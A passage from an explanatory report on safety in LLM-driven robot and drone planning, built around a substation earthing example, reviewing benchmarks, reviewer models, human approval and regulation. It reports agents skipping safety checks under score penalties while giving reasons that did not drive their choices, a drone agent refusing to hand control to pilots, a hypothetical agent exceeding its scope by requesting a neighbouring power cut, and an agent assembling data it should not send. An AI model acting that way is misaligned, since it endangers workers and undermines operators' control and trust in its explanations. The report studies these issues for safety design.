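| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% | 30.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.4% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 10.7% |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to avoid them over a long plan. Part of this gap arises because small error rates compound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled single actions correctly 96.4% of the time, and a model that did as well on each of 12 independent hazards would avoid all of them only about 64% of the time. With examples and guidelines, 60.9% of Claude's plans were free of hazards, close to that figure. With the plain prompt, only 31.3% were, so the model also overlooked many hazards that it would probably have recognised if asked.

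Better prompting therefore helps a lot, but this is weak evidence that a capable model doesn't need a rule book. The guidelines summarised the hazards in the benchmark, so the researchers had effectively given the model a list. Most of Gemini's improvement came from the list and the examples, and only 2 points came from reviewing its own plan. The plain prompt is a closer test of how models handle unlisted hazards, and with that prompt the best model completed about a third of the jobs safely.

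Self-review raised the share of safe, successful jobs for four of the nine models and lowered it for the other five. GPT-5 mini produced more hazard-free plans after reviewing them, but the share of jobs it completed fell from 80% to 61%. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, lost a third of its safe successes. Similarly, self-evaluation helped only the stronger models in Herron and colleagues' drone agents.

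Some of the hazards the benchmark counts are minor, such as a dirty plate or an open fridge, so a job that fails the safety test may not have harmed anyone. But even with the improved prompts, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered about 15% of the hazards in the second-highest of the four severity classes, which includes switching on a microwave with a sponge inside.

Many failures came after the job was done. In 62% of Gemini's unsafe jobs, the only hazards were ones it left behind, such as an appliance still running. At the substation, an agent with this weakness might earth panel 7 correctly but leave its door open.

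### A second model that reviews the plan

If models judge actions better than they plan, a designer can give the two jobs to different models. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling*, the construction study, has GPT-4 write the schedule and a second model supervise it. The supervisor was Gemma 3, Llama 4 or Mistral 7B. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a schedule that gives the robot's location, action, cargo and remaining battery at every step.
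2. The supervisor checks the order of tasks, the robots' skills and loads, the battery and the format of the commands.
3. If it finds an error, it describes the error and repairs the schedule with as few changes as possible.
4. The supervisor checks the new version. After three unsuccessful repairs, the system reports that the job is infeasible.

The reported results cover two simulated single-robot jobs. In one, a robot had to build a wall of nine bricks, and each unit of distance used a quarter of its battery. GPT-4's draft plan left the robot stranded at the wall with an empty battery. In the other, a robot had to scan a small grid, and the draft missed a corner. All three supervisors repaired both drafts, usually by adding one charging stop or one scan. Even Mistral 7B, a far smaller model than GPT-4, repaired both, so a reviewer does not necessarily have to be as capable as the planner.

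However, these tests provide little evidence about hazards. They check battery use and coverage, and an ordinary program could check both with a few lines of arithmetic. In one accepted repair, Llama 4 sent the robot to the charger along a route on which it arrived with exactly 0% battery. The schedule passed because the rule required only that the battery never fall below zero. A real robot would need a reserve, since a slightly longer path or a cold battery would leave it stranded, possibly in front of an escape route. A supervisor with common sense about batteries should have added a reserve, but Llama 4 followed the written rule as literally as a conventional checker would.

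Other researchers train a reviewer specifically to judge physical danger. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, separate from the planner, that was trained on 15,100 pairs of a camera image and a proposed action. It classifies whether each pair is hazardous and explains why. Such a reviewer could detect the plastic sheet as the drone approaches, but it cannot detect a danger that only a later step creates. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each action looks safe in the kitchen as it was before the plan starts. The PlanGuard model therefore checks the whole plan together with an image of the surroundings. SAFER (Khan and colleagues, 2025), which Farag and colleagues cite as evidence that review can help, also uses a separate model to give the planner feedback on safety.

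The smallest versions of PlanGuard have 0.8 and 2 billion parameters so that they can run quickly on modest hardware. The 2-billion-parameter version correctly judged 87% of the plans in a test set split evenly between safe and unsafe plans. That is good for a model of its size, but it still misjudged about one plan in eight. Its training plans also came from everyday scenes generated for the purpose, so a substation would need its own training plans.

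### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Adding a reviewer multiplies two probabilities, but only if the planner and the reviewer fail independently. If the planner writes a dangerous plan in 10% of jobs and the reviewer misses 13% of dangerous plans, then

0.10 × 0.13 = 0.013

so about one job in 77 goes ahead with a dangerous plan. The 10% is an assumption, and the 13% is roughly PlanGuard's overall error rate. If the reviewer tends to overlook the same hazards as the planner, it may miss half of the planner's dangerous plans instead of 13%, and the result is one job in 20. In the worst case, it misses all of them and adds nothing.

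Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on how much such errors overlap. They had three different models label each training plan as safe or unsafe and took the majority verdict. To test this method, three human experts relabelled a random 1% of the plans without seeing the models' answers. The individual models had F1 scores between 89.9% and 91.7%, and the majority verdict had 95.7%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe plans that are labelled unsafe with the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct.) The majority verdict agreed with the experts on 96% of plans.

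Voting helped, so the three models did not all make the same mistakes. But their errors do not appear to have been independent either. Three independent judges who are each wrong 9% of the time would reach a wrong majority on 3 × 0.09² − 2 × 0.09³, or about 2.3% of plans, whereas the actual figure was 4%. This is weak evidence, because the difference amounts to two or three plans out of about 140, and the calculation treats F1 as if it were accuracy. The judges also received a hint about the danger from the process that created each task, and a reviewer at a working site would not have that hint.

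Models from different developers still learn from similar text, so they may share gaps. For example, they may all lack information about one manufacturer's switchgear that appears only in a paper manual. The planner and reviewer usually also use the same site model, so they share its errors. A designer can reduce the overlap by choosing a reviewer from another developer, giving it its own camera images and withholding the planner's reasoning, which might persuade the reviewer. These steps don't make the errors fully independent. Even if they did, reducing the rate in the example to one dangerous plan in 100,000 would take five such reviewers, all independent of one another.

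### Are better planners safer planners?

If planners become safer as they become more capable, a reviewer has fewer unsafe plans to catch. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* tests whether they do with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks that cover physical dangers, including electrical ones, and breaches of social norms, such as privacy violations.

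In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The instruction is harmless, but the robot could carry it out dangerously. The benchmark's danger counter starts at zero and rises if the robot puts the knife on a table near a child, but not if it puts the knife in a drawer. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero. The model can read in the task description that a child is near the table, but it has to infer that this makes the table a dangerous place for the knife. A conventional program checks the plan by running it, and always gives the same plan the same verdict.

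At the substation, closing the earthing switch while the conductors were live would raise the counter. The description given to the model would include the fact that panel 7 was live and an explanation of how the switch worked, but no warning against closing the switch while the panel was live.

The benchmark uses four measures:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feasibility, F | Share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal, safely or not |
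| Safety, S | Share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal without triggering a danger |
| Safety precision, S/F | Share of the feasible plans that are safe |
| Safety intention, SI | Share of tasks for which the plan avoids danger, even if it would not work |

To measure safety intention, the program runs every action, even if its preconditions don't hold, and counts the dangers. For example, a plan that tests panel 7 before earthing it but leaves out opening the door is infeasible. It still counts towards safety intention because it puts the dangerous step in the right order.

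The researchers tested 23 models in November 2025 on 1,044 of the harder tasks. They found that safe completion is close to the product of planning ability and safety intention:

S ≈ F × SI

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans reached the goal in 93.0% of tasks, or about 971. Of these plans, 468 were safe and 503 triggered a danger, a safety precision of 48.2%. Its safety intention was 50.3%, so the formula predicts that it would complete 46.8% of tasks safely (0.930 × 0.503), close to the measured 44.8%. If the model planned perfectly but were no more aware of danger, it would complete at most 50.3% of tasks safely. If it kept its planning ability but matched the safety intention of GPT-5, the best model in the study, it would complete about 76% safely, according to the formula.

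The product and the last column in this table are calculated from the published figures:

| Model | F | SI | F × SI | S | Feasible but dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 46.4% | 23.8% | 19.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
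| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 46.8% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 18.5% |

Turning on reasoning in DeepSeek V3.2 nearly tripled its share of safe plans, but it also raised the share of plans that would work but cause harm from 32% to 43%. Without reasoning, the model failed at many tasks before it could do anything dangerous. Which version is safer therefore depends on what happens when a plan fails. At a site where a technician does the job whenever a plan fails, the version with reasoning would cause more accidents.

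### Larger models and three exceptions

Among the 18 open models, planning improved much faster with size than safety intention did. For every tenfold increase in parameters, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points, safe completion by 12.0 and safety intention by only 4.5. Safety intention was between 38% and 57% for all 18 models. On this trend, an open model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match the best proprietary one, so increasing size alone will not be enough.

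Safety intention may overstate how well the weakest models recognize danger, though, because a plan that omits half the necessary steps may also omit the dangerous one. Llama 3.2 scored 41.4% although it produced almost no working plans, and for models with moderate feasibility, F × SI overestimates safe completion by up to 8 points. If small models avoid danger partly by accident, awareness of danger improves more with capability than the nearly flat trend suggests. The researchers checked by hand whether the model had tried to avoid the danger in 50 plans and agreed with the automatic verdict each time, but 50 plans from many models are too few to rule out accidental avoidance. Safety precision, which excludes failed plans, rose from 37% to 57% when DeepSeek V3.2 used reasoning.

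Three proprietary reasoning models did much better than the rest on safety intention: GPT-5 scored 81.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 71.6%. This is the study's best evidence for relying on better models, because it shows that awareness of danger can improve a great deal. Neither proprietary status nor reasoning alone explains the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which are also proprietary but ran without reasoning, scored 50.3% and 54.5%. The open models that used reasoning stayed below 57%, and two of them became worse planners with it. The researchers suspect the training methods, but the developers do not publish enough detail to confirm this. A buyer therefore cannot infer from a model's size, price or planning score whether it belongs to the better group.

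Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model, planned slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored slightly lower on safety intention. It was the best planner of the 23 models, failing to produce a valid plan in only 0.4% of tasks, yet 28.3% of its plans were dangerous, according to the paper's abstract. The main text gives 28.7%, probably because that figure includes the 0.4% of tasks without a valid plan.

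The researchers chose these tasks because a panel of models had found them difficult, so the rates are likely to be lower on ordinary jobs. The best model also handled physical dangers better than breaches of social norms. GPT-5 safely completed 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers, but about one in eight of its plans for these tasks was still dangerous.

Models were also more likely to choose the dangerous plan when the safe one needed extra steps. In a substation, testing for voltage before earthing a panel is one such step. Irrelevant information made their plans less safe too, and a real site model contains hundreds of places and objects unrelated to the current job. Adding between 2 and 64 unnecessary actions to the descriptions of 50 tasks lowered seven models' scores by an average of 15 points for feasibility and 19 for safe completion. GPT-5 mini's feasibility score stayed almost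 perfect, but its safe completion score fell by 23 points. An operator watching only the completion rate would not notice the drop in safety.

### Will a newer model check before it acts?

In DESPITE and CAPSafe, the model is given all the facts it needs, but an agent at a substation may have to gather them first. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested whether four models would do so, three of them newer than those in the two benchmarks. The scenarios come from fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity and involve no robots. The model must decide whether to put a system into service at once or look at safety evidence first. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. Looking at the evidence deducts up to 60 points.

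Claude Opus 4.8 looked at the evidence in 96% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and the older o3 in 48%. All four looked more often when the possible harm was greater, with o3 rising from 15% for negligible harm to 89% for severe harm. When the evidence showed a problem that required cancelling, the models cancelled in 88% to 100% of cases. These results support relying on more capable models, since an agent that behaved the same way at panel 7 would usually take the measurement and act on the reading.

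A points penalty for looking at the evidence had the opposite effect and made models look less often. In a selected set of 50 scenarios, every model always looked when there was no penalty. With a 60-point penalty, Opus 4.8 looked in 72% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 33%, Sonnet 4.6 in 32% and o3 in 18%. Some of this drop is sensible under the scoring. If every undiscovered problem leads to a failure, looking raises the expected score only when the penalty is below 150 times the probability of a problem. At a probability of 10%, the limit is 15 points, so a model that doesn't look when the penalty is 60 points is maximising its expected score.

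At 70% the limit is 105 points, so the models should always have looked. But raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased how often GPT-5.5 looked only from 60% to 74%, and Sonnet 4.6 from 60% to 81%. The models nearly always explained their decisions as weighing pros and cons, and often cited the probability even though it had little influence on what they did. An engineer who reads an agent's reasons for skipping a test should not assume that those reasons produced the decision.

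Fetching a second voltage tester also uses time and battery power. An agent told to minimise delays might decide that a test is not worth the trip, especially if the control room has already reported that the supply is cut. If the job permission required a valid reading, the agent would not be allowed to make that decision.

A more capable agent also does not necessarily stay within its permissions. Suppose a developer shelves its next model after finding in internal tests that it does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A company whose safety case relied on that model being better would have to wait, with no date for a replacement.

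At panel 7, the agent could exceed its authorised scope by asking the control room to cut the supply to a neighbouring panel to give the robot more room to work. A weak model would probably not think of this, but a stronger one might, and it might also write a convincing request. The limits on what the agent may do therefore become more important as the model improves.

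## The case for keeping a person in authority

Supporters of human authority argue that a competent, accountable person should approve every hazardous step and be able to take over at any time. For example, if an agent asks the control room to cut power to a neighbouring panel, the engineer on duty can refuse, perhaps because they know the panel feeds a hospital or doubt that the job requires the cut. A person can notice things missing from the site model and stop a job for a reason nobody has written into a rule. Unlike a language model, a person can also lose a licence or face prosecution for a bad decision.

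*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) makes the strongest claim for this view, that requiring an operator's confirmation completely removes the risk of model errors during execution. In its system, the operator sees a summary of the proposed mission, the model's reasoning and the code, and nothing runs until the operator confirms. The claim would be true only if operators spotted every error in the plans they confirmed, but experiments show that people miss many.

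### Four levels of control

"Human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements:

| Level | At the substation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The technician confirms all five tasks, one by one | Many requests, each showing only one step |
| Approve the plan | The technician checks the five tasks together before the start | The agent may rewrite the plan after a jammed drawer |
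| Supervise with a veto | The technician watches the cameras and can stop the robots | Work continues if the technician misses something |
| Review afterwards | An engineer reads the voltage record and switching times the next day | The review comes too late to prevent harm |

A site can combine these levels in one job. The thermal image might need only review afterwards, while the earthing switch gets its own approval just before the robot moves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval as a way to avoid making people confirm every step. Plan approval works less well for an agent that re-plans, unless any change to a hazardous step cancels the approval.

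Commercial drone operators can often overrule the drone. In TechTarget's *AI drones undertake high-risk jobs along the supply chain*, the head of the delivery company Dexa says its pilots load the mission, watch a screen and can order a drone to land, fly to a safe zone or open its parachute. A cargo drone from another company, Air, waits for a person to approve its landing, but its software chooses a landing place if no approval arrives, so it can land without approval.

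Reviewers' habits can also change a system's level of autonomy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals become a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy claims. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If a technician approves every plan within two seconds, the site effectively has no plan approval, even if its procedures require it.

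### How a permit to work divides authority

Hazardous sites divided authority between people long before they had scheduling agents. A *permit to work* is a written authorisation for named people to do a specified job at a specified place and time, with stated precautions. The details vary from site to site, but for electrical work the procedure typically runs as follows:

1. The control-room engineer agrees to take the circuit out of service.
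2. An authorised person isolates the panel, locks the switches so that nobody can restore the supply, tests that the conductors are dead, earths them and issues the permit.
3. The person in charge of the work checks the precautions and signs to accept the permit.
4. When the work is finished, that person signs the permit back. Only then may the authorised person remove the earths and locks and the control room restore the supply.

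The job at panel 7 is mostly step 2. The robot does the testing and earthing that the permit depends on, so a mistake would endanger the people who later open the panel trusting the signature. The authorised person should sign only after seeing evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the tester's own record and a contact on the earthing switch.

The agent can prepare the paperwork, but it should not request the isolation, report the test or issue the permit. The procedure is safe partly because the person who wants the work done cannot also declare the circuit dead. If one agent fills all three roles and confuses panel 7 with panel 8, the error will pass through every step.

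### How many robots can one person supervise?

A person with authority over several machines needs time for each of them. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long an operator needs to get it working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use neglect time as a measure of autonomy and derive from such measures the *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate at once:

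fan-out ≈ neglect time / interaction time + 1

An operator's fan-out is the number of robots they can manage at once. It equals the time a robot can work unattended (its neglect time) divided by the time the operator must then spend on it (its interaction time), plus one. Suppose an inspection robot runs for 12 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While it runs, the operator can help 12/2 = 6 others, so counting the first robot, the fan-out is 7.

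*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) derives the same expression for robot arms that collect training data, but uses it to find the minimum number of robots that would keep a person constantly busy. A hazardous site needs an operator with time to spare. With seven robots in the example, the operator would have no spare time, even if the robots requested help strictly in turn.

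They won't, so queues form. This table gives calculated averages for robots whose running and interaction times vary randomly (with exponential distributions) around 12 and 2 minutes:

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 0.3 min |
| 4 | 53% | 1.1 min |
| 7 | 81% | 3.2 min |
| 10 | 96% | 6.9 min |

The calculation assumes that problems arise independently, but a gust or a lost radio link can affect every drone at once. If all seven robots raise an alarm together, the last one waits 12 minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from trials with a single robot that supervising ten would take up only 8.5% to 30.8% of an operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once.

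Operators also need time to notice a problem and understand it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) distinguishes waits while the operator solves the problem, while the operator deals with other drones, and before the operator responds to a new situation. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included waits in a multi-drone simulation. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. It still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where people dealt only with exceptions. The same reductions would cut the seven robots in the example to between two and four.

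One person has supervised much larger fleets. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a US military research system designed for a single operator and up to 250 vehicles. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Monitoring a swarm also differs from judging whether each hazardous step is safe.

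Extra robots can also create work for people on the ground. In a simulation from *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), demand for human support rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to between 96 and 100 with four, on the paper's normalised daily scale. Adding two robots made late deliveries slightly more common, because staff had to help the robots and the robots had to wait for staff. A substation that relies on technicians to free jammed drawers could have the same problem.

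### How well people judge robot plans

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. GPT-4o wrote some of the plans, and half of all the plans shown were wrong. People judged 76% of the plans correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

When given an explanation, participants judged 88% of the plans correctly. But the explanation stated whether the plan was right, so they got about one in eight wrong even after reading the answer. The researchers had also written the explanations. An agent that has misunderstood panel 7 will give an explanation that is just as fluent but wrong.

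In another version, participants chose the step from which the model should rewrite the plan. Their accuracy was 69%, although they trusted the planner slightly more. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers suspect that people judge a plan less critically after asking for a revision. This matters at a site where a technician asks the agent for a correction and then approves the new version.

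Watching a simulation of a robot's plan can help people judge whether it will work. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) automatically built simulations from robots' maps of their surroundings. They had 93 people watch either a video of the mapped scene or a simulation of the robot carrying out the plan, then predict whether the plan would succeed. The simulation improved accuracy by up to 18% for plans that failed because a precondition was missing. One such plan had a one-armed robot pick up a mug before opening the fridge, which left it no hand for the door.

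The simulation did not significantly improve people's judgments of plans in which every action worked but the final result might be wrong. It could display an error message when a precondition failed, so people benefited most where a program had already found the mistake. A plan checker could reject plans with failed preconditions without human review, leaving people to judge the plans for which the simulation helped them least.

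In another experiment, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied office-work requests that look harmless in isolation (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the command are both allowed, but the agent has already put data in the file that the auditor should not receive.

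Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
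| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the fourth display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each display.

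The study's volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, and an electrician judging a switching plan would know far more about the danger. But half the requests in the study were unsafe, while nearly all requests at a substation would be safe, which would probably make reviewers less watchful. If the agent wrote a dangerous plan in 10% of jobs, the rate assumed earlier for a reviewing model, and an approver let through 24.2% of those plans, a dangerous plan would go ahead in about one job in 41.

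Hossain and colleagues also had the evidence-gathering program block requests on its own. For one agent, this cut the share of runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that when a program can establish that an action breaks a limit, it should refuse the action rather than show a person the evidence and leave the decision to them.

### Taking over from a robot

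In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested when people intervene while supervising a robot. Their 27 participants watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and get stuck at a prearranged point in each. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new destination. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced users, who waited until the robot was closer to the point of failure.

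Experienced users gave the robot time to solve its own problem, which is sensible when the worst outcome is a robot stuck in a tunnel but would be dangerous if the robot were drifting towards a live conductor. The participants also had only one robot to watch and knew that it might get into trouble. An operator who has seen 200 uneventful inspections would probably react later than they did.

Reaction time is only part of the delay when a person has to take over. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring the time until a person acknowledges the alert, the time until that person is competently in control, and what the agent does meanwhile. Suppose it takes 5 seconds in total for a person to gain control of a drone flying at 5 m/s. With the braking and position error assumed earlier, the drone would need 31 m to stop, compared with 8 m for an automatic monitor.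 A person therefore cannot be the main protection against a collision, though they can still decide whether a job should continue.

The agent also has to learn what the person did. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) presents a case study in which a robot requests remote help after a physical action fails, and the system gives the language model the new state before the task continues. If a technician frees the jammed drawer and takes out the tester but the agent receives no update, it may send the wheeled robot to collect a tester that is no longer there.

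### What the operator has to see

A multi-drone study presented at the 2026 IEEE Aerospace Conference shows what happens when the display leaves out something important. Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, had a supervising agent based on GPT-4o divide a search between three drones. The operator's screen had four parts:

- the telemetry and progress of each drone
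- a map with planned routes, current positions and the paths already flown
- a record of all messages, from which the operator could open the exact prompts and model outputs
- a text box for commands

The team made four live flights, with a safety pilot for each drone. Two flights worked, except that one drone missed its last waypoint in the wind and its pilot had to bring it home. During one of these two flights, the operator made an unplanned request for a drone to return early and hand its waypoints to another, and the agents carried it out. In the other two flights, the supervising agent reported that safety conditions were not met and declined to take control from the pilots. The researchers suspected a discrepancy in the reported altitude.

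Under pressure, the operator kept repeating the command. The prompts and model outputs were available, but reading them during a flight is slow. Ludwig and colleagues concluded that the system needed clearer confirmations and another way to regain control. The refusals did no harm because the safety pilots were still flying. A handover in the other direction, from agent to person, must not require the agent's consent.

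Drone researchers divide *situational awareness* into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. *FleetScape* (2026) notes that many multi-drone displays scatter the information over camera feeds, status panels and maps, and leave the operator to combine it. Ludwig and colleagues' display makes the drones' positions and routes easy to see, but judging a hazardous step also requires the conditions that make it safe. For the plan with the blurred thermal image, the approval screen might show:

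| What the operator needs | Entry on the screen |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | Check that panel 7 is dead and earth it |
| The exact action | The two-armed robot closes the earthing switch in panel 7 |
| The evidence and its age | The tester found no voltage at 14:02 |
| Anything that changed since | The control room restored the supply at 14:10, and nobody has tested the panel since |
| The consequence | The switch would close on conductors that may be live |
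| The choices | Refuse, order a new test, or stop the robot |

As with status reports, these entries should come from instruments and switching records, not from the agent.

The operator may also have to check many photographs after an inspection. *UAV-SwarmAgent* generated routes for up to five drones from a single sentence, but even a successful mission could leave dozens of reported images to review. The researchers did not test human operators, so they do not know how many errors people would catch.

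A system can get someone's attention through touch as well as through a screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people who monitored ground and air vehicles rated their awareness of hazards higher with touch signals than with visual displays alone, without a higher workload. Those were self-ratings, though, and a vibration on the wrist cannot convey why a switch is dangerous.

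### What the law asks of the person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers must catch.

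A scheduling agent is likely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, but probably not if it only arranges for photographs to be taken. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including machinery law.

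European drone law already defines the remote pilot of an automatic flight as the person who monitors the drone's course and can change it at any time. A technician who approves a plan and then leaves the screen would not meet that definition. Flights beyond the pilot's sight usually also need an authorisation based on a risk assessment.

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for a small drone's flight and gives that person final authority over it. *GURU* notes that, without a waiver, one person may not fly, command or act as observer for more than one drone at a time. This limit applies however capable the agent is.

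In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule that would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would make an operations supervisor responsible for a company's flights, while flight coordinators would monitor them and step in when necessary. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists infrastructure inspection among the uses that would no longer need case-by-case exemptions. In July 2026, an official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said that the final rule would closely resemble the proposal. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported in early December that the rule was still under review, with a deadline of 7 December.

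These aviation rules cover the drone at the substation, but not the wheeled robot or the robot that operates the earthing switch. For those robots, the authority to approve and stop work comes mainly from workplace safety law and the site's permit system.

### When approval becomes a habit

Critics of human approval object that people stop reading requests they almost always accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as part of *automation bias*, in which people overlook problems that an automated system does not flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. According to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are busy with other tasks.

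Software developers already approve agents' actions every day, and in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) they described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

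Supporters reply that a site should ask for only a few, carefully chosen approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives 500 and is tired by the three-hundredth, although its results come from modelling, not tests with people. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes automatically blocking dangerous actions and allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it.

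At a substation with 40 jobs a day like the one at panel 7, a technician who approved all five tasks in each job would make 200 decisions. At 33 seconds each, the median with Hossain and colleagues' best display, these would take 110 minutes. Approving only the operation of the earthing switch would take 22 minutes and leave the technician more time to look at each request, but the tasks that need approval must be identified correctly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that screening requests by risk was the only method claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and that no product in use had adopted it.

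Sending people fewer approval requests solves only part of the problem. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so habit built up over months can't explain why they approved a quarter to half of the unsafe requests. They often couldn't tell that a request was unsafe. A well-rested technician who gets one request a day may also miss that the agent has confused panel 8 with panel 7 if both the plan and the screen show the wrong number.

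Approval is therefore most useful where the person has information that the agent did not supply. The technician could read the plate on the hot panel and enter its number before seeing the agent's plan, so that the safety layer can check the number against the plan. This order also follows a finding, cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), that people rely less on a computer's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. A person at the panel can also notice a plastic sheet or a colleague in the next bay. A program is better suited to checking whether a voltage reading is older than the last switching operation.

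A site can measure how well its approvers catch dangerous requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends mixing wrong proposals into the normal stream and blocking them before they take effect. If approvers caught 45 of 50 such proposals, the measured rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. A site making a cautious safety case would then assume that approvers miss roughly one dangerous request in five, and would need another layer to stop those requests.

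## The case for certifying the system like other dangerous machinery

Engineers have long used a method called *functional safety* to protect people from presses, furnaces and chemical reactors when an operator makes a mistake. They list the hazards, estimate how often each would arise, decide how many accidents are tolerable, and design a safety function reliable enough to keep accidents within that limit. They can rely on a component only if someone can show how rarely it fails, and nobody can yet show this for a language model. The model may therefore plan the work at panel 7, but the safety case must hold even if the plan is wrong.

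The main standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. According to Ladkin (2008), the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 1997, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a system has reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), as English law requires. A risk meets this test when reducing it further would take effort far out of proportion to the benefit.

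### Integrity levels

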